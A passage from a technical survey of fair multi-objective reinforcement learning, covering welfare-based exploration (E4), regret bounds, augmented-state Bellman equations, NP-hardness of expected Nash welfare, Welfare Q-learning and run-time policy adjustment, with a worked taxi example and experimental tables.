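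Mistakes are also harder to define. Standard theory counts the actions that are clearly worse than the best one. But when the best policy takes each of two actions half the time, we cannot tell from a single action whether the agent is acting fairly. We need to know the probability with which the agent chose it, and the right probability depends on the starting state.

Cousins and colleagues therefore judge whole policies. At each step, their agent must either take an exploratory action or output a policy for the current state. With high probability, the welfare of every policy it outputs must be within ε of the best possible from that state, and the number of exploratory actions must stay within a fixed limit. The agent learns nothing about rewards or transitions while others use its policy, and an adversary may then put it in any state.

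Their algorithm, E4, adapts the E3 algorithm that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. It treats a state as *unknown* until it has tried every action there a set number of times, and always takes the least-tried action in such a state. Once a state is known, E4 estimates its rewards and transition probabilities from the data. What it does next depends on how easily it can get from there to an unknown state:

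- If it has a reasonable chance of reaching one within T steps, it spends up to T steps trying to do so.
- Otherwise, it computes the policy with the highest welfare in its estimated model and names that policy.

A named policy is nearly optimal because the agent is unlikely to reach unknown states within T steps, and discounting makes later rewards negligible.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of exploratory actions is at most of the order of

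$$|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|\,\bigl(K\log_{1/\gamma}K\bigr)^3\,\log\frac{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\,g}{\delta},\qquad K=\frac{\lambda R_{\max}}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

where g is the number of beneficiaries and R_max is the largest reward. Extra beneficiaries cost little. With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 0.05, going from 10 beneficiaries to 1,000 raises the bound by 38%. Accuracy is expensive, since halving ε multiplies the bound by more than eight.

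This guarantee is theoretical, and its bound on the number of actions is too large to be practical. For 10 states, 2 actions, 2 beneficiaries, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and λ = R_max = 1, the formula gives about 250 billion actions before any constant factor. Like the running-time result, the guarantee doesn't cover the geometric mean.

Any harm from exploration falls on the people affected, and Cousins and colleagues warn that some groups may bear an unfair share of it. An alternative is to start from an existing policy and allow only changes that don't make it worse. They consider this reasonable where mistakes are dangerous, but it makes the existing policy, with any bias it has, the standard of comparison.

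### Regret, and the cost of measuring a product

Another measure of how much welfare the agent loses while learning is *regret*, the total gap over T runs between the best possible welfare and the welfare of the policy the agent used. Mandal and Gan analyse an optimistic algorithm that assumes the rewards are known. Before each run, the agent considers every set of transition probabilities consistent with its data, and follows the policy with the highest welfare under the most favourable set. If the run goes badly, the agent learns that those probabilities were too favourable.

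For S states, A actions, H steps per run, n beneficiaries and rewards between 0 and 1, their bounds are as follows, without constants and logarithms:

| Welfare function | Regret is at most | Some process forces at least |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Gini | $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Product (Nash) | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AT}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAT}$ |

Regret grows with √T in every row, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the upper bound on the average gap. The bounds for Nash welfare grow exponentially in n because Mandal and Gan measure Nash welfare as a product of values, which can be as large as $H^n$. Dividing by $H^n$ turns their upper bound into $nHS\sqrt{AT}$ and their lower bound into $n2^{-n}\sqrt{SAT}$, neither of which grows exponentially in n.

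The geometric mean is the natural scale because it has the same units as the values themselves. On that scale, the process used to prove the lower bound is no harder with many beneficiaries than with one. All its beneficiaries receive the same reward, and an agent that misses the best action gives each of them about H/2 instead of (1/2 + Δ)H, so the geometric mean falls by about ΔH for any number of beneficiaries. With H = 10, Δ = 0.05 and ten beneficiaries, the geometric means are about 5 and 5.5, while the products are about 9.8 million and 25.3 million.

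The lower bound then no longer applies, but that doesn't provide a good upper bound for the geometric mean. If all the values stay above some c, an error of at most ε in each value changes the geometric mean by at most εH/c. Mandal and Gan's argument for the minimum then gives a bound H/c times as large, with no exponential term.

Small errors matter far more when a value is close to zero. If nine people have a value of 10 and the tenth has 0, raising the tenth to 0.001 raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 4. Without a minimum level c, taking roots in Mandal and Gan's bound still gives a guarantee, but it grows with $T^{1-1/(2n)}$. Under this guarantee, halving the average gap would take $4^n$ times as many runs, or about a million times for ten people. A better analysis might improve on this. The exponential lower bound comes from the choice of scale, but learning may still be hard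 when someone's value is near zero.

For the minimum, Mandal and Gan also consider beneficiaries who care about their total over all T runs. If the taxi produces (3, 0) in two runs out of five and (0, 2) in the other three, each district gets six rides, which matches the best possible minimum of 1.2 per run. Ordinary regret would still be 1.2 in every run, because each policy leaves one district with nothing. Under the more lenient measure based on totals, the upper bound falls to $HS\sqrt{AT}$, provided n is not too large. In the algorithm that achieves this bound, two learners compete, one choosing policies and the other putting weight on the beneficiaries who are doing badly.

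### Larger problems

A table of occupancies is impractical when there are millions of states. Neural networks can represent the policy instead, and the slopes of W again show how to train it. If θ stands for the network's parameters,

$$\nabla_\theta W(\mathbf V)=\sum_i\frac{\partial W}{\partial v_i}\,\nabla_\theta V_i.$$

An algorithm that estimates how to raise one expected return can therefore make this estimate for each beneficiary and take a weighted sum of the results. Under a Gini function, the weights depend only on how the beneficiaries currently rank from worst off to best off. The algorithm must compute these weights from returns averaged over many runs, because applying W to each run's returns separately would train it for expected welfare instead. Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep-learning algorithms to Gini welfare and tested them in three domains.

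When the participants are interchangeable, the designer can use the simpler method from the section on welfare functions, which is to maximise the average return and assign roles at random. Tu and colleagues use this to avoid tracking individuals. Their network takes the number of participants in each state and outputs how many should take each action, so the size of its input doesn't grow with the number of participants.

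They first tested it on machines that wear out and compete for a limited number of replacements, a problem small enough to solve exactly. With two machines, the learned policy had a Gini score of 14.12, against an optimum of 14.19. With five, it scored 12.96 against 13.77, and training one network on two to five machines at once raised this to 13.28. The Whittle index, an established rule for such problems, scored 12.47. When replacement costs followed a different pattern, the learned policy stayed within about 0.5% of the optimum.

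Their larger test simulated taxi dispatch and pricing in 15 zones of New York. The objective added the platform's revenue to the Gini welfare of the drivers' expected earnings:

| Method | 60 taxis | 180 taxis | 300 taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prices and dispatch | **420.6** | **597.0** | **602.1** |
| Learned prices, dispatch optimised one step at a time | 353.8 | 475.0 | 503.1 |
| Fixed price, lowest-earning driver first | 259.6 | 307.8 | 317.8 |

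The 19% to 26% advantage over dispatching one step at a time suggests that planning where taxis will be needed later benefits drivers as well as the platform. The bottom row is weaker evidence against prioritising low earners, because that method also used a fixed price multiplier of 5.10, while the learned multiplier averaged between 1.38 and 3.04.

A decision such as "send three taxis to the airport" doesn't specify which three. In a smaller test with four zones, Tu and colleagues carried out the same decisions first by choosing drivers at random, then by always choosing those with the lowest identification numbers. Average earnings were similar, but the Gini score was clearly lower under the fixed order. The random assignment is therefore part of the policy, and replacing it with a sorting rule removes the fairness guarantee. The guarantee also requires identical participants, so it doesn't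 cover drivers with different vehicles or working hours.

### When the welfare function is not settled

The flow constraints don't depend on W. If the people responsible haven't agreed on a welfare function, the designer can show them the value vectors that result from optimising several candidates under the same constraints. If the agent is still learning, it should store the whole reward vector, because a record of welfare scores would be useless once W changed. E4, the algorithm from Cousins and colleagues, stores reward vectors, so it can keep using what it has learned when the welfare function changes.

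Solving the problem again for each set of Gini weights may be too slow with a neural network. In their later paper on fair Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues train one network that takes the weights as an input. They start from Envelope, an algorithm that does this for ordinary weighted sums, and choose each action by its Gini score. A second version also tracks the rewards collected so far, and a third does this and randomises its actions.

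One argument for tracking past rewards uses the example of an agent that has already collected (10, 0) and can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Suppose welfare puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the lower and higher values. If only future rewards count, (5, 5) is better because it scores 5 and (0, 10) scores 2. If past rewards also count, (0, 10) is better because the total of (10, 10) scores 10 and (15, 5) scores 7. This is a good reason to use memory when every run should be fair. But memory cannot raise the highest attainable welfare of expected returns, which a stationary policy already reaches if it may randomise.

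The later paper also proves that at least one policy with the highest Gini score is also best for some weighted sum. For the taxi, this is true only if mixtures count as policies, because the best point under Gini weights of 0.75 and 0.25 is (1.2, 1.2), which neither deterministic plan reaches.

In tests on managing two endangered species, gathering three kinds of resources and advertising seven products, with five training runs each, the new methods had the highest Gini scores. The paper also reports *hypervolume*, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies dominates:

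| Method | Species (10⁴) | Resources (10⁵) | Advertising (10⁹) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 2.35 ± 0.18 | 17.51 ± 3.73 | 10.55 ± 1.96 |
| Gini score | 2.22 ± 0.19 | 16.92 ± 1.63 | 10.45 ± 2.40 |
| Gini score and past rewards | 2.34 ± 0.07 | 20.38 ± 1.49 | 10.51 ± 2.42 |
| Gini score, past rewards and randomising | **2.91 ± 0.20** | **24.40 ± 2.22** | **10.62 ± 2.45** |

Replacing the weighted sum with a Gini score did not improve hypervolume by itself. The full method clearly outperformed Envelope on the first two tasks, but the differences in advertising were much smaller than the variation between runs.

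People choosing a policy may prefer a few options to a network that can produce thousands. The portfolios of Kim and colleagues, described in the section on welfare functions, are small sets of policies in which, for every power mean, at least one policy does nearly as well as possible. Finding each policy means maximising a single concave W, so the procedure at the start of this section can be used when the decision process is small.

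For the taxi, the single policy with value vector (1.5, 1) guarantees 83% of the best score for every p. A portfolio of two policies can raise this guarantee to at least 91%. One policy is "always ride", with value vector (3, 0). The other chooses (3, 0) with probability 0.45 and (0, 2) otherwise, which gives it the value vector (1.35, 1.1). For every p, at least one of the two reaches the 91% level. The operator then only has to ask the city whether a higher total number of rides would justify leaving district B with none.

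## Computing a policy that maximises expected welfare

When a designer applies W to each run's total reward and averages the results, the best action can depend on the rewards the agent has already collected. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example in which W is the minimum. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and both outcomes lead to the same state. The agent then chooses between the same two rewards. If it remembers the first reward, it picks the other one, so every run totals (4, 4), with a minimum of 4. If it sees only the current state, it picks the wrong reward half the time, whether or not it randomises, so half of its runs have a minimum of 4 and half have a minimum of 0, for an average of 2.

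The loss from having no memory can be larger with more beneficiaries. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent then picks one user to leave out and gives 1 to everyone else. An agent with memory leaves out the user who already has a reward, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. An agent without memory leaves out that user with probability 1/n. Otherwise somebody gets nothing and the geometric mean is 0, so its expected geometric mean is 1/n.

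### The augmented state

Adding the accumulated reward to the state solves this problem. The *augmented state* is the pair (s, **c**), where **c** is the discounted sum of the vector rewards received so far in the run. If two histories lead to the same state with the same **c** and the same number of steps left, they allow the same final totals, so the agent can ignore their other differences.

Peng and colleagues use this fact to extend Bellman's equation. Let V(s, **c**, t) be the highest expected welfare of the whole run's total when t of the T steps remain. Then

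$$V(s,\mathbf c,0)=W(\mathbf c),$$
$$V(s,\mathbf c,t)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V\bigl(s',\;\mathbf c+\gamma^{T-t}\mathbf R(s,a),\;t-1\bigr).$$

The exponent T − t is the number of steps already taken. The proof works backward from the end. With no steps left, the run's total is **c** and its welfare is W(**c**). With t steps left, each action adds a known vector to **c** and leads to each next state with a known probability. The agent can make a separate plan for each next state, so the value of an action is the average of the best values that can follow it. W is applied only to the final total, so it need not be split into contributions from individual steps.

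The maximum is over single actions, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic. When the objective was the welfare of expected returns, the optimal policy in the taxi example had to choose by coin toss.

The agent also needs to know how many steps remain. Suppose W is the sum of square roots and the taxi is in A with one ride there already recorded. With two steps left, it should move and then ride in B, because that gives (1, 1), which scores 2, while riding twice in A gives (3, 0), which scores 1.73. With one step left, it should ride, because moving gains nothing. Peng and colleagues state that ignoring the remaining time can lose almost all of the attainable welfare. Their example doesn't prove this, because a policy that ignores the time and repeats one of the two actions throughout still gets more than half of the best welfare.

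If the process never ends, the designer can cut it off after enough steps, because discounting makes the omitted rewards negligible.

### Solving the taxi example backward

Let W be the geometric mean. The taxi can reach seven augmented states before its last action, and the table gives the best final welfare after each possible action:

| Steps left | District | Collected so far | Ride | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
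| 1 | A | (2, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | B | (1, 0) | **1** | 0 |
| 1 | B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | A | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | (1, 0) | 0 | **1** |
| 2 | B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A | (0, 0) | **1** | 0 |

With one step left, only a taxi in B that has already given a ride in A can reach a positive score. With two steps left, a taxi in A with (1, 0) can get there by moving to B. At the start, giving a ride leaves the taxi in A with (1, 0). The best plan is therefore ride, move, ride, with a total of (1, 1).

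The best plan changes if the taxi starts with a ride in B carried over from the day before. Three rides in A then give (3, 1), with a geometric mean of 1.73, while ride, move, ride gives (1, 2), with a geometric mean of 1.41. The taxi should now stay in A, although its location and remaining time are the same as before.

Nothing in this example is random, so the operator can write the plan as a list of three actions, and the taxi can follow it without tracking **c**. If the rewards or the next state are random, the policy usually has to depend on **c**.

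### An equivalent problem with a single reward

The augmented state also allows the designer to replace the vector reward with one number. If the agent has collected **c** and receives **r**, the designer pays it the gain in welfare, W(**c** + **r**) − W(**c**). *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* proves that this works. Writing **c**₁, **c**₂, … for the accumulated reward after each step, the payments add up to

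$$[W(\mathbf c_1)-W(\mathbf 0)]+[W(\mathbf c_2)-W(\mathbf c_1)]+\dots+[W(\mathbf G)-W(\mathbf c_{T-1})]=W(\mathbf G)-W(\mathbf 0).$$

Every intermediate term cancels, and W(**0**) is the same for all policies. The policy with the highest expected total payment is therefore the one with the highest expected welfare, and any algorithm for a single reward can search for it. If W is the sum of square roots, the payments for the taxi are:

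| Plan | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 1.73 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | **2** |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.41 |

W(**0**) has to be finite, which rules out the sum of logarithms. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by adding a small constant to each total before taking its logarithm.

If the vector rewards are discounted, **c** must be their discounted sum, the state must also record the current discount γ^k after k steps, and the payment becomes W(**c** + γ^k **r**) − W(**c**). The payments must be added without discounting, or the intermediate terms no longer cancel. Standard software discounts rewards by default, so this is easy to get wrong. Discounting the payments in the table by 0.5 per step gives totals of 1.29 for (3, 0) and 1.25 for (1, 1), so the agent would choose the wrong plan. The training rule printed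 in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* discounts the payments, so it agrees with the theorem only when γ = 1.

In that paper, the scalar rewards from a single run add up to that run's welfare, so averaging these totals over runs gives expected welfare. The paper also says it maximises the welfare of expected returns, which is a different objective.

### Why the exact problem is hard

The number of augmented states can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Fan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can maximise expected Nash welfare in general. By contrast, maximising the Nash welfare of expected returns is a convex problem.

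The proof starts from the problem of dividing m indivisible items among n people to maximise the geometric mean of the values they receive, where each person values a bundle at the sum of its items' values to them. Earlier work had shown that this problem is *APX-hard*, meaning that for some constant factor, even getting within that factor of the best answer is NP-hard.

Fan and colleagues turn the items into the states of a decision process, which the agent visits in a fixed order. In the state for item j, the agent chooses a person i to receive the item. The reward vector has person i's value for the item in position i and zeros elsewhere. When the run ends, the return vector lists each person's value for their own bundle. A policy within a given factor of the best Nash welfare gives a division of the items within the same factor, so finding such a policy is at least as hard as finding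 such a division. The process is deterministic, so the problem is hard even without uncertainty.

Suppose two people share five items, worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 to both. The best division gives one person the two larger items and the other the three smaller ones, for totals of (6, 6). If the agent instead gives each item in turn to whoever has less so far, it ends with (7, 5). To see that the second item should go to the same person as the first, the agent has to work out how the remaining items can be combined.

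### Rounding the accumulated rewards

Peng and colleagues make the problem manageable by accepting a small error. Their method, *reward-aware value iteration*, solves the extended Bellman equation after rounding every entry of **c** down to a multiple of some unit α. Items worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can give a different **c** for every possible division, and rounding merges most of these vectors. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each of the d components has about T/α possible values, so the work for each step is of the order of

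$$|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|\left(\frac{T}{\alpha}\right)^d.$$

Each rounding lowers each component by less than α, so over T steps and d components the total change is less than dTα. If W changes by less than ε whenever the entries of its input change by less than δ in total, then α = δ/(dT) is small enough to find a policy within about ε of the best expected welfare.

This result is consistent with the hardness proof. The exponent d makes the method efficient only when the number of components is fixed, while the proof covers cases where the number of people grows with the problem. Even with two people, finding the exact best division is NP-hard, but rounding can find a good one quickly.

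The guarantee also requires a single δ that works for all totals. The geometric mean fails this condition because, if one person has x, raising the other from 0 to δ adds √(xδ), which grows without bound as x increases. Peng and colleagues use the sum of ln(vᵢ + 1) as a smooth substitute. If the number of steps is fixed, the totals are bounded and the geometric mean has a suitable δ, but that δ can be very small.

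The guarantee requires a lot of computation even for a smooth function. With two components, 100 steps and ε = 1, Peng and colleagues calculate that α must be 0.0025. That allows 40,000 values for each component, or 1.6 billion combinations for every state and step. In practice, a much larger unit may work. In their experiments with whole-number rewards and no discounting, α = 1 causes no rounding. With α = 2, the reward for a single ride was rounded to 0, and the taxi's score fell to 0.

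When the transition probabilities are unknown, Peng and colleagues combine their method with exploration based on Kearns and Singh's E3 algorithm. They prove that the number of actions the combined algorithm takes is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps but exponential in d. The algorithm also needs the best attainable welfare as an input, because its stopping rule depends on it. They don't test the combined algorithm.

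### Welfare Q-learning

*Welfare Q-learning*, the algorithm that Fan and colleagues propose, learns directly from experience. For each state and action it stores a vector **Q**(s, a), an estimate of the future rewards. After k steps, it chooses the action that maximises

$$W\bigl(\mathbf c+\gamma^k\mathbf Q(s,a)\bigr),$$

apart from occasional random exploration. When an action pays **r** and leads to s′, the algorithm moves **Q**(s, a) towards

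$$\mathbf r+\gamma\,\mathbf Q(s',a^*),\qquad a^*=\arg\max_{a'}W\bigl(\gamma\,\mathbf Q(s',a')\bigr).$$

The agent takes past rewards into account when choosing an action but not when updating the table. For each action, the table therefore stores only the one future that would look best to an agent that had collected no rewards.

In the taxi example, with the step number in the state and the smoothed logarithms as W, the table's predicted final totals are (3, 0) for riding first and (0, 2) for moving first. The taxi rides and now has (1, 0). The predicted final totals are then (3, 0) if it stays and (1, 1) if it moves, so it moves and finishes with (1, 1). This is the total from the best plan, although the table didn't predict it at the start.

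This doesn't always work. If the taxi has five steps, the best total is (2, 2), with a geometric mean of 2. After the taxi's first ride, the algorithm compares (5, 0) for staying with (1, 3) for moving. It sends the taxi away too soon and finishes with (1, 3), whose geometric mean is 1.73. The option of giving one more ride in A and then moving is missing from the table, because a taxi that had collected no reward would stay in A.

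Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm may not find the best policy, but they claim to prove that its table converges to a unique set of values that updates leave unchanged. The two-action example from the previous section is a counterexample. Its actions always give rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively, with γ = 0.9. If action 1 were the best next action in a table that updates leave unchanged, its entry would be (10, 0). The entry for action 2 would then be (9, 1), which has a higher geometric mean, so action 2 would be the best next action instead. The same argument rules out action 2, so no such table exists. With a constant learning rate, the values never converge.

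In Fan and colleagues' experiments, Welfare Q-learning nevertheless had the highest average Nash welfare in both a taxi task and a task of gathering gold, gems and swords. It scored lower on the taxi task when it chose actions from the same table without considering past rewards. In the gathering task, an agent that maximised a weighted sum of the rewards neglected swords, and when the experimenters raised the reward for a sword to 50, it neglected gems instead. The same increase hardly changed the mix of items that Welfare Q-learning collected.

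Peng and colleagues later compared it with their own method on a 15 × 15 grid, where a taxi had 100 steps to serve between two and five groups of passengers. Two of the other methods spent an equal share of the time on the best policy for each group. The average geometric means over ten random initialisations were:

| Method | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-aware value iteration | **7.56** | **5.00** | **2.19** | **2.31** |
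| Each group's best policy in turn, known process | 6.41 | 3.46 | 1.12 | 0 |
| Each group's best policy in turn, learned | 5.14 | 3.25 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Welfare Q-learning | 5.34 | 2.80 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
| Equally weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reward-aware value iteration should be exact here, because α = 1 involves no rounding, but other results show that it sometimes missed the best policy. With two groups and the minimum as W, it scored 3.00, while using each group's best policy in turn scored 4.07. With a power mean (p = −10) as W, it found a policy that scored 5.279, which is the score for totals of five and six rides. That policy's minimum was therefore 5, higher than the 3 it reached when maximising the minimum itself. This suggests an error in the implementation.

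Computing time also became a problem. Peng and colleagues report that, for the geometric mean, the computation took about two minutes with two groups and an hour and a half with five. For a power mean with p = 0.9, it took 119 hours with five groups.

### Adjusting a trained policy at run time

An operator may already have a policy that maximises the sum of the components and may not want to retrain it. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* leaves that policy, π, unchanged and trains a separate network on recorded runs of π with some random actions mixed in. The network estimates Q̃(s, **c**, a), the expected future gain in welfare if the agent takes action a and then follows π. At run time, the agent uses the probabilities

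$$\pi'(a\mid s,\mathbf c)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda\tilde Q(s,\mathbf c,a)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,e^{\lambda\tilde Q(s,\mathbf c,a')}}.$$

With λ = 0 the policy stays the same, and a larger λ gives more weight to welfare. The formula comes from maximising the estimated gain subject to a limit on how far the new probabilities may move from the old ones.

Suppose the taxi's original policy rides with probability 0.9 in either district. After one ride in A, with two steps left and the geometric mean as W, riding again has an expected gain of 0. Moving has an expected gain of 0.9, because the taxi will then ride in B with probability 0.9. Setting λ = 1 raises the probability of moving from 0.1 to 0.21, and λ = 5 raises it to 0.91. If the original policy never moved, no value of λ would make the taxi move, because the formula multiplies the original probability of moving, which would be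 zero.

The paper tested the method on a maze with three resources, using ten random seeds, and on a farm with four crops, using five. These are the results when proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm, trained the original policy:

| Policy | Maze, total | Maze, lowest component | Farm, total | Farm, lowest component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the sum | 290 | 0.03 | 700 | 0.01 |
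| Same policy, adjusted at run time | **296** | 0.22 | **804** | 0.03 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 280 | **57.05** | 483 | **52.12** |

The adjustment raised the total, but the lowest component was still close to zero. Training on Gini welfare raised that component above 50 in both tasks but gave a lower total. With two other learning algorithms, however, the lowest component stayed below 3 even after training on Gini welfare.

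The adjustment worked better in a third task, managing two endangered species, where the adjusted policies produced the highest minimum populations of all the methods. It may work best when the original policy already sometimes takes actions that help the worst-off component.

### Rewards after deployment

An agent trained on a scalar reward no longer needs to receive rewards once its policy is fixed. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose actions depend on **c** still needs them to keep **c** up to date. The run-time adjustment has the same requirement.

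This causes no difficulty in a video game or in online trading, where the software that calculates rewards is still available, but it can be a serious obstacle for robots. Researchers who train robots to fold clothes or open doors may measure success with thermal cameras, motion-capture sensors and accelerometers that are too expensive to install wherever the robots will work, and that may fail even where they are installed. A simulator may calculate rewards from internal variables that nobody can observe in the real world.

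If the reward follows from what the agent can observe, as when the taxi counts its own rides, a simple calculation is enough. Otherwise, Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict rewards from recorded steps. But replacing the real rewards with predictions can change which policy is best.

To show this, they add a safe option to their first example. The agent can now choose a route that always ends with (3, 3), or take the gamble that pays (4, 0) or (0, 4) and then choose between the same two rewards. A model trained on past runs predicts the average, (2, 2), for the gamble. The average minimum depends on what the agent can see:

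| Agent | What it does | Average minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the real rewards | Takes the gamble, then picks the missing reward | 4 |
| Trained on real rewards but later sees only predictions | Takes the gamble, then has to guess | 2 |
| Follows the best policy without real rewards | Takes the safe route | 3 |

After the gamble, the second agent's augmented state contains (2, 2), which never occurred in training and doesn't show which reward is missing.

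Vamplew and Foale recommend training the agent on predicted rewards from the beginning if the real ones will be unavailable later. This works in their example, where the predicted total after the gamble is (6, 2) or (2, 6). Both have a minimum of 2, so the agent takes the safe route.

The same advice can fail in other cases. Suppose the gamble instead pays (8, 0) or (0, 8) and the run then ends. The model predicts (4, 4), so an agent trained on predictions prefers the gamble to (3, 3), even though the minimum reward actually received is always 0. The model averages the rewards before W is applied, which is the same mistake as using the welfare of expected returns when the welfare of each run matters.

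It is safer to hide the real rewards from the policy during training but still use them to score each run. The agent then learns to act on the information it will have after deployment, and its score reflects what the beneficiaries actually receive. Vamplew and Foale mention research on agents that have extra information only during training, which offers methods for doing this.
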